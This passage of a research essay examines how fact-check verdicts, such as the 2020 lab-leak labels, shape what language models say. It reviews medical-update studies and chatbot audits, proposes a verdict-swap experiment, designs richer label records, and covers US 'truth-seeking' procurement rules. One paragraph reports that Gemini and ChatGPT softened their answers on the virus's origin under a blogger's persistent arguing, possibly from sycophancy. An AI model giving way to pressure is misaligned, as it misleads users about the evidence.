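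Eight models labeled the 512 questions as supported, refuted or not having enough information. They gave the outdated label in 32% to 41% of cases, which Vladika and colleagues interpret as reliance on old knowledge. But random guessing among the three labels would have produced the outdated one 33% of the time. The models mostly didn't give the newer label either. Six models' answers matched the old labels slightly better than the new ones, while those of Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 matched the new labels better. The models did badly on the questions, but the results are only weak evidence that they favor old answers.

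Vladika and colleagues also searched OLMo's public training text and found that it mentioned older reviews more often than newer ones. They reasonably suggest that this repetition strengthens outdated knowledge. However, OLMo was one of the two models that did better on the new labels, which doesn't fit that explanation well.

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) offers contrary evidence. It took multiple-choice questions about current medical guidelines and changed the year so that an older guideline gave the right answer. The models' accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of what it had been for current guidelines. Models therefore don't always favor older text. Whether they do may depend on whether the newer version is well known, as a major guideline often is and an updated review often isn't. The result also suggests that a model asked what a careful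 fact-checker could have known in March 2020 may answer with what people learned later.

Both of those tests rely on memory. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, tested models with the new evidence included in the prompt. They assembled 1,709 changes to clinical guidelines, gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline, and asked for an up-to-date recommendation. Another model, GPT-5, graded the answers.

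| Model | Recognized the change | Clinically correct | Applied the change fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

Even for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the 14 models, the share of changes it fully applied was about 20 points lower than the share it recognized. When models failed to apply a change fully, they usually weren't repeating the old advice. Of Qwen3-4B's answers, 41.5% fell short of applying the change fully, but only 5.9% kept outdated content. Many of the other failures left something out, such as a condition on who should get a treatment. Two clinicians examined 144 incomplete answers and judged 61 clinically wrong.

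Answers kept old content most often (10.7%) when the new guideline changed how strong or certain a recommendation was, compared with 3.0% when it added something new. The comparison is a little unfair because an addition leaves less old advice to keep. But moving a claim from "false" to "unproven" is also a change in certainty, so it may be one of the harder updates for a model to make. Telling Qwen3-4B to prioritize the new evidence reduced outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3% but had no clear effect on how many changes it applied fully.

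A model can give a good explanation without having weighed the current evidence. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models justifying outdated cancer treatments with evidence that was valid under earlier standards. This mistake is harder to spot because the evidence is real.

### After the CDC changed its page on vaccines and autism

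The CDC's reversal on vaccines and autism could be a good test, because the agency changed its position without any new finding to support the change. A chatbot that weighs the evidence should answer much as it did before, while one that repeats the CDC should now give less certain answers. Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison of chatbot answers from before and after the change.

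Vaccines Today's *Vaccine information* quotes an earlier answer from GPT-4, which said there was "no credible scientific evidence" for a link between vaccines and autism. At the time, that matched both the research and the CDC's position, so we can't tell from the answer which of the two the model was following. Asking a current chatbot the same question would change the model, its training text and the web pages available to it all at once. If the chatbot searches the web, it may find the CDC's new statement that studies have not ruled out a link, as quoted in CIDRAP's *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*. It may also find news stories that reject the new statement, such as the Los Angeles Times' *CDC replaces website on vaccines and autism with false and misleading statements* (2025).

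The US government's own chatbot, America.gov, is designed to avoid the conflict. The White House launched it in September 2026, promising "simple answers only from official government sources." In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder asked it 37 questions, including some on autism and vaccines, and reported that it got some right and some wrong. Its health answers cite agencies that Robert F. Kennedy Jr. runs, including the CDC. If it works as promised, the answers users get will change when an agency's position changes, whether or not the evidence has changed.

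Other audits are hard to compare over time. NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 18% of answers in 2024 and 35% a year later, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). But in 2024 most chatbots declined most questions about news and politics, which kept them from repeating false claims in those cases. The audits also don't follow the same claim through a change of verdict, since NewsGuard tests claims in the month they spread. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* says that chatbots begin to cite new debunks as they appear. This is consistent with repeating verdicts, but the chatbots could also be weighing the evidence that a good debunk contains.

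An audit's scoring can also favor answers that repeat the verdict. In February 2025, researchers asked five chatbots ten questions in each of five areas of health, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. They judged 49.6% of the 250 answers "problematic." eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of 'Highly Problematic' Health Answers* reports that the faults included drifting from scientific consensus and hedging that gave "false balance." Penalizing those faults makes sense for a question such as whether vaccines cause autism, but in 2020 it could have marked down a chatbot for correctly saying that nobody had ruled out a laboratory accident as the origin of COVID-19.

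### What chatbots say about the virus's origin and about masks

There is little published evidence on what recent chatbots say about the origin of the virus. The clearest example is Opper's *Was Covid-19 created in a lab?*, a page where the AI company displays the answers of six models from early 2026. All six answered "No," but their explanations differ. That answer is defensible because the question was about creation.

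| Model | How its answer treats an accidental escape |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Says that a leak and a creation "are different claims" |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Calls the escape of a natural virus an open question |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mentions the escape of a natural virus separately, without judging how likely it is |
| Sonar Pro | Argues against creation and a leak together |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Argues against a leak, then concludes that there is no proof of creation |
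| Kimi K2.5 | Doesn't mention an escape |

Three of the six models distinguished "engineered" from "escaped", which several fact-checkers failed to do in 2020. The other three either merged the claims or left one out. Grok's summary of official opinion was also out of date, because it named only the FBI and the Department of Energy as favoring a laboratory origin and left out the CIA. None of this shows in the unanimous "No". The test is informal, with one question and one set of answers, and most of these models already have newer versions.

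Silent Lunch's *A Brief Example of the Problem With Wikipedia and LLMs*, an opinion post, describes longer conversations. Gemini and ChatGPT at first favored a natural origin, while Grok was more neutral. Gemini wrote that the weight of evidence "strongly favors" a natural origin, citing Wikipedia. The blogger, who thinks a leak is at least as likely, argued with Gemini and ChatGPT until both softened their answers. He had told Gemini to change its answer only if his points were persuasive, but chatbots often give way to persistent users, so the change may reflect that tendency more than reconsideration. He could have checked by arguing just as hard for a natural origin in a fresh conversation.

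There seems to be no published audit of what current chatbots say about masks. A useful audit would test them separately on whether masks work, whether trials have shown that they do, and whether the public should wear them. A chatbot that answered all three questions with the CDC's recommendation would be repeating a verdict, while one that distinguished the effect of wearing a mask from the effect of a policy promoting masks, and surgical masks from cloth ones, would at least be reporting the evidence.

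### An experiment that would decide the question

None of these studies changes only the verdict. Lu and Setiawan vary names and dates, and Germani and Spitale vary the author. Zeng and colleagues come closest because they also tested models with only the old recommendation and with no guideline, but the advice and the evidence change together in their material.

A verdict-swap experiment would change the fact-checker's verdict while keeping the evidence the same. Researchers would choose recent or invented claims that the model cannot have seen and summarize the evidence about each without words such as "debunked." They would then prepare three versions of each summary, with the verdict removed, kept or reversed, and ask the model how probable the claim is. The table shows what two imaginary models might answer about a claim rated "False."

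| Version | Model that weighs the evidence | Model that repeats the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict removed | 30% | 30% |
| Verdict kept ("False") | 28% | 5% |
| Verdict reversed ("True") | 32% | 90% |

A simple measure is the odds that the claim is true under the reversed verdict, divided by the odds under the original one. For the model that weighs the evidence, this ratio is (0.32/0.68) / (0.28/0.72), or about 1.2. For the model that repeats the verdict, it is (0.90/0.10) / (0.05/0.95), or 171.

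The researchers would also need to vary the evidence while keeping the verdict fixed, because a model that ignored both would also score close to 1. They should also run the test without evidence. A model should give a fact-checker's verdict some weight when it has no evidence, but less once it can see the evidence. If "False" changes the answer as much with the evidence as without it, the model is using the label in place of the evidence.

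Some of the claims should have mixed evidence. When the evidence is overwhelming, a model may ignore a reversed verdict because it looks like a misprint. The lab-leak labels did their damage in a case where either verdict might have seemed reasonable to someone who hadn't seen the details.

All of this tests how a verdict in a prompt affects a model's answers. To test its effect in training, researchers could fine-tune three copies of one open model on the same articles, again with the verdict removed, kept or reversed, and then question the copies without the articles. They would then show each copy the same new evidence for a claim. If the copy trained on "False" changed its answers less than the copy trained without a verdict, the label would have made the model harder to correct. Invented claims are best for this, partly because using real ones could mean training a model on reversed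 verdicts about vaccines.

The same setup could show whether a label on one claim changes a model's answers about related claims. One article might report that a fictional virus shows no sign of engineering and rate the claim that it was man-made "False." The researchers would then ask each copy whether a natural version of the virus could have escaped from a laboratory. The article contains no evidence against an escape, so if the copy trained with the label says no more often than the copy trained without it, the label caused the difference.

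Fine-tuning on a few hundred articles gives a model much less exposure to a verdict than pretraining, in which a famous verdict may appear thousands of times. Researchers could approximate that repetition by including some verdicts far more often than others in the fine-tuning data. They could also compare model versions by giving the prompt version of the test to each new release of a chatbot with web search turned off. Nobody seems to have made that comparison.

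## How can training data allow for verdicts that may change?

A dataset row such as "COVID-19 came from a lab: false" combines several claims that deserve different verdicts. Changing the label to "true" would not fix this, and "unproven" would be only a little better. A better record would separate the claims and keep the date, the reasons and the later history of each verdict.

### One record, rebuilt

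The table shows how a careful fact-checker might have written the record at the end of March 2020 and updated it since. The percentages are illustrative, and another careful fact-checker could have chosen different ones.

| | Scientists engineered the virus | A natural virus escaped from a laboratory by accident | Someone released the virus on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, March 31, 2020 | Probably false | Unproven | Almost certainly false |
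| Probability that it is true | 5% to 20% | 10% to 50% | Under 1% |
| Reasons | A published analysis of the genome found no sign of engineering | The genome would look natural either way, and outsiders have not seen the laboratory's records | Nobody has produced evidence of intent |
| Harm if people wrongly believe it | Threats against scientists | Blame for laboratory staff | Hostility toward Chinese people |
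| Revisions | May 2021: PolitiFact withdraws its rating because scientists disagree. 2023: a declassified report shows that nearly all US intelligence agencies reject engineering | February 2021: USA Today drops its verdict on this claim. January 2025: the CIA joins two agencies that favor a laboratory origin, none with high confidence. June 2025: a WHO group favors animals but calls the laboratory question inconclusive | None |
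| Verdict, December 2026 | Probably false, but disputed | Unproven | Almost certainly false |

A fuller record would add a column for a virus that researchers had changed by growing it repeatedly in cells or animals.

The verdicts barely change between 2020 and 2026. Newsrooms had to rewrite their labels in 2021 mainly because the labels were too strong or covered too many claims. This record would have needed new entries under "Revisions" but almost no corrections.

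A model trained on the bare row can learn only that "false" tends to follow a statement about COVID-19 and a laboratory. It may also become more likely to answer "false" when someone asks whether a natural virus could have escaped. A model trained on the rebuilt record could learn that the genome is evidence against engineering but is little help in judging whether there was an accident, and that an agency's change of position in 2025 did not settle the question.

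Models learn from text, so a developer would first have to turn the table into examples. Each column can supply one question about what people knew in March 2020 and another about what they know now, with answers that give the reasons. A few such examples cannot outweigh thousands of pretraining pages that call the theory "debunked." They are more useful late in training, when a developer adjusts how the model answers, or as test questions.

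### What the extra fields cost

Dates are the easiest addition. Each record should include the dates of the claim, the check and every revision, and should keep old versions instead of overwriting them. This takes seconds for new fact-checks, but some older ones have no date to recover. A more serious problem is that models often ignore dates, as the tests with old medical guidelines found. Developers can train a model to use dates by including the same question with different dates and answers. For example, the CDC did not recommend masks for healthy people on March 3, 2020, but did on April 3.

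Reasons take longer to write, but fact-checkers have usually written them already, so dataset builders only have to keep them. The reasons show which labels depend on the same study or agency. Dataset builders can also add a degree of confidence, which most fact-checks lack. Training on a 15% probability that a claim is true, instead of the label "false", doesn't push the model towards certainty. It also lets the developer choose the threshold for calling a claim false, much as Betz wanted scientists to leave the choice of threshold to the public.

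A fact-checker's probabilities are guesses, but people can check them in bulk. If a fact-checker gives 200 claims a probability of 10%, about 20 should turn out to be true. This works only for claims that somebody eventually settles, and the origin of the virus may never be one of them.

Whether a claim is unproven and whether it would be harmful if believed are different questions, so they need separate fields. With both, a developer could have a chatbot promptly warn someone who asks about drinking bleach, without making it overconfident when a virologist asks about furin cleavage sites. NewsGuard already records harm separately. However, a person who fills in both fields may judge a claim less likely to be true because it is frightening. Having two people fill them in without seeing each other's answers could prevent this, at roughly twice the cost.

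Splitting compound claims is the most expensive of these changes, but it would have helped the lab-leak labels most. If a post says that scientists engineered the virus and released it deliberately, "false" means only that at least one part is wrong. In *Yesterday's News*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024) found that some datasets even apply the verdict on one claim to the whole article that contains it. If one of an article's ten claims is false, applying that verdict to the whole article mislabels the other nine. Verhoeven and colleagues explain that labels for single claims are more accurate but can cost too much to collect, and that a claim in isolation loses the context readers would have had. Keeping the original wording next to the separated claims preserves that context, but the labels are still expensive to collect.

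### How a YouTube audit labeled the lab-leak theory

*Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions* (Jung, Juneja and Mitra, 2024) compares how much COVID-19 misinformation YouTube's search returned in the United States and South Africa. For ten days in early 2023, automated accounts ran 48 searches and collected about 915,000 results from 10,139 different videos. The fact-checking organization PesaCheck had listed the lab-leak theory as one of eight misinformation topics, but the researchers did not treat every video about it as misinformation. They relied on a declassified report in which the US National Intelligence Council considered both a natural origin and a laboratory leak plausible but rejected the claim that the virus was a biological weapon.

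Videos about the virus's origin in Wuhan therefore got their own category, whether they argued for or against a leak. Videos claiming that someone had engineered the virus as a weapon counted as supporting misinformation. Paid crowd workers and one of the researchers labeled 3,075 videos by hand and put 228 of them in the origins category.

The scheme is clearly better than a single "false" label, but it also counted a video as supporting misinformation if it promoted terms such as "Kungflu" without criticism. This mixed facts with values, because the term is offensive but makes no factual claim about where the virus came from. A separate field for harm would have kept the two judgments apart.

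The team also removed the origins category before the final model was ready. A classifier with five categories reached an accuracy of only 71%, so the team merged the origins videos with neutral and irrelevant ones under "neither." The best model with three categories reached 85%. The merged categories suited an audit that only needed to count misinformation, but they gave a documentary about the lab leak the same label as a news report about dengue fever. A model trained on the merged data could not learn which questions are open.

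Jung and colleagues then checked whether their treatment of the lab leak had affected their main finding, that the top ten results contained more misinformation in South Africa. The difference was 0.49 on a standard scale. It rose to 0.57 when they left out the origins videos and fell to 0.37 when they counted them as misinformation, so the finding held in every case. Anyone who builds a dataset with disputed labels could run the same check with little effort.

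### Keeping labels and models up to date

Even a good record goes out of date if nobody rechecks it. Software can revisit each fact-check regularly and flag any page that has changed or disappeared, as when PolitiFact moved its article on Li-Meng Yan to an archive. If about one verdict in 500 changes, as corrections by European fact-checkers suggest, a dataset of 13,000 claims would contain about 26 changed verdicts, which one person could read in a day or two.

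But the software would miss every outdated verdict that its publisher never corrected. If each verdict listed the authorities behind it, then when an agency reversed itself, a developer could find all the labels that relied on that agency. A person should still decide what to do with them, because changing a verdict to match some reversals, such as the CDC's on vaccines and autism, would make it less accurate.

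Point-in-time evaluation tests whether a system reaches a reasonable verdict using only the evidence available on a given date. A developer could give a model documents from before April 2020, then current ones, and ask the same questions each time. The model should call an accidental leak unproven both times but change its account of what the CDC recommends. Without the date limit, a system can get credit for hindsight, though Lu and Setiawan found that later web pages had a small effect. Most of the work is in dating the pages. Even with correct dates, a model could answer from memory unless the claims come from after its training data ends.

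With retrieval, a chatbot looks up documents before it answers, so its answers can reflect a changed verdict within hours without any change to the model. This should help most with simple changes of status, such as retractions. But a model may not fully apply the evidence it finds, since even the best model that Zeng and colleagues tested did not always apply new guidelines fully. A search can also turn up propaganda, or an official page that has become less accurate, so retrieval works better if the system gives more weight to pages that include their evidence than to pages that contain only a verdict.

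Changing the model itself is slower. Retraining a large model from scratch is far too expensive for one changed verdict, but developers regularly train new models anyway and can correct the labels first. Training new models also helps with new subjects. Verhoeven and colleagues cite several studies in which misinformation classifiers did worse on periods they had not been trained on, although in their own tests the differences between years were smaller than they expected.

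Until a model is retrained, a developer can fine-tune it on corrected examples or change a small share of its parameters to alter one answer. Both methods cost less than retraining, but the model's answer to a question about a laboratory leak may change to "unproven" while its summary of the pandemic still describes the theory as "debunked." The developer would have to test many related questions.

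### False balance and delay

Softer labels such as "unproven" could make settled falsehoods look open, as the CDC's revised page on vaccines and autism does. Suppose a dataset labels 1,000 claims "false," and 950 are false while 50 are open questions. Changing every label to "unproven" would correct 50 labels but make the other 950 less accurate. The claim that 5G spreads COVID-19 should stay labeled "false," and the softer label should go only to claims with thin or mixed evidence.

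False balance also does harm beyond the individual claim. Harris, in *Misinformation, Content Moderation, and Epistemology*, argues that misinformation can make people distrust accurate information as well as deceive them. Harris gives the example of Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese intelligence officer who stayed at his post on a Philippine island for about thirty years because he did not believe the Second World War had ended. His training had taught him to expect faked messages, so he dismissed newspapers, family photographs and even his brother's voice. A chatbot that treated every verdict as doubtful would encourage the same mistake. But Harris also warns that heavy-handed moderation can worsen the effects of misinformation, so calling an open question "false" can also damage trust.

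A developer can look for both errors by testing people as well as models. Wihbey, Kopec and Sandler, in *Informational Quality Labeling on Social Media*, argue that platforms should judge labels by whether they help users assess information and its sources, not only by whether they slow its spread. Researchers could ask people who had read a chatbot's answer which parts were established and which were disputed. If readers concluded that scientists are divided over 5G, the answer was too tentative.

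Detailed records also take time, which may be short in an emergency. Ben Saunders argues that temporary censorship of vaccine misinformation is legitimate during a pandemic, when open debate works badly. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* replies that even sincere governments struggle to recognize when such an exception applies, and often spread confusing or false messages themselves. The WHO's tweet that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne" is an example of such a message.

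The need for speed justifies quick action by platforms more than it justifies bare labels in training data. A platform may have to deal with a post today, while a developer usually trains on the label months later and has time to recheck it. Guardrails and chatbots with web search also need fast decisions. For these, the separate field for harm lets a developer add a warning before anyone has reached a verdict.

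The number of labeled claims is a harder problem. Facebook reportedly labeled 180 million messages during the 2020 US election season, according to Wihbey and colleagues. Many of those posts must have repeated the same claims, but there would still be too many for anyone to write a full record of each. It makes sense to begin with claims that are widespread and poorly understood, since the verdicts on them seem the most likely to change.

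### One authority or many?

Labels that follow an authority can change when politicians replace the people who run it. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* argues against relying on any central authority, whether an AI system or a body of experts. Developers who rely on one can't know that a claim is misinformation unless they know that the process that selected it is reliable, and they can't know that the process is reliable unless they already know that the claims it selects are misinformation.

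If developers followed the expert consensus, they would still have to decide which consensus to follow and when it had changed. Experts sometimes accept a consensus for practical reasons while keeping their doubts. The philosopher Peter Vickers has compiled 30 examples of scientific facts that should last, such as that the Sun is a star, but few political disputes depend on facts like that.

This circularity matters less where someone can settle a claim independently. Salary records show whether members of Congress raised their own pay, and developers can use many claims of that kind to identify reliable fact-checkers. No such record exists for the origin of the virus, and a fact-checker who has been very accurate about salaries may be no better than anyone else at judging that question.

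The paper favors having many human intermediaries, such as journalists, podcasters and civil society groups, contest one another's claims, with AI as one more participant. A dataset built this way would store several fact-checkers' verdicts on the same claim, along with their reasons. The Bristol team instead dropped every claim on which fact-checkers differed. A developer could also publish the records and let outsiders submit evidence against a verdict.

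A chatbot has to give some answer, so its developer still has to weigh the verdicts, and counting them is not enough because many may rest on the same experts. The paper also accepts that open debate can replace a truth with an error when a mistaken minority argues well. Even so, records from several sources have an advantage over a single official source, because a government that rewrites one agency's page does not change the reasons everyone else recorded.

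### What the US "truth-seeking" rules require

President Trump's Executive Order 14319, signed in July 2025, tells US agencies to buy only language models that follow principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality." Under the order, models "shall acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory" (Federal Register, 2025). A model that followed this rule in 2020 would have described the claim that COVID-19 came from an accidental laboratory leak as unproven rather than debunked.

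In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the White House's Office of Management and Budget then told agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, user guides and a way to report bad answers. Vendors do not have to show how old their training labels are or what reasons supported them.

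Agencies may also ask for, but don't have to, the instructions that govern how a model responds to incomplete or contradictory information, and its test scores on ambiguous and straightforward questions. Those scores could be very useful, because a good model should hedge about an accidental leak but not about 5G, and a test with only one kind of question would miss either overconfidence or needless hedging. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

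The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, has changed how much it demands of contractors. Its March 2026 draft required them to "make commercial efforts to ensure" compliance with the principles, and its June draft dropped that qualification, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The final version calls for "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factually, according to Will's (2026) *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. That version keeps the duty to acknowledge uncertainty in a separate phrase that begins with "must," so contractors may not be able to rely on "reasonable efforts" to meet that duty.

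According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and covers products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. A day later, the Pentagon issued its own templates for putting the principles into contracts. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that compliance is mandatory but officials can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase.

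These rules don't govern what developers sell to the public, although a company may not want to maintain a separate model for the government. They also don't specify who decides what is true. Lawfare objects that OMB's memo does not explain how a model should judge whether an analysis is accurate, since models only reflect patterns in their training text. That claim about models goes too far, because they do make some use of evidence they are given. But the memo doesn't define "reliable information," and an agency would need a standard for testing a model's answer about the origin of COVID-19.

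The government is also a party to some of these disputes. The White House's website treats a laboratory leak as established, so a model that calls the origin unproven contradicts it while following the executive order. Under the GSA clause, the government may test models for "truthfulness" and for "other factors determined by the Government," and may suspend their use at any time. Will notes that the June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. A vendor worried about losing a contract might train its model to agree with official statements, even though OMB does not tell agencies to treat those statements as the standard of truth.
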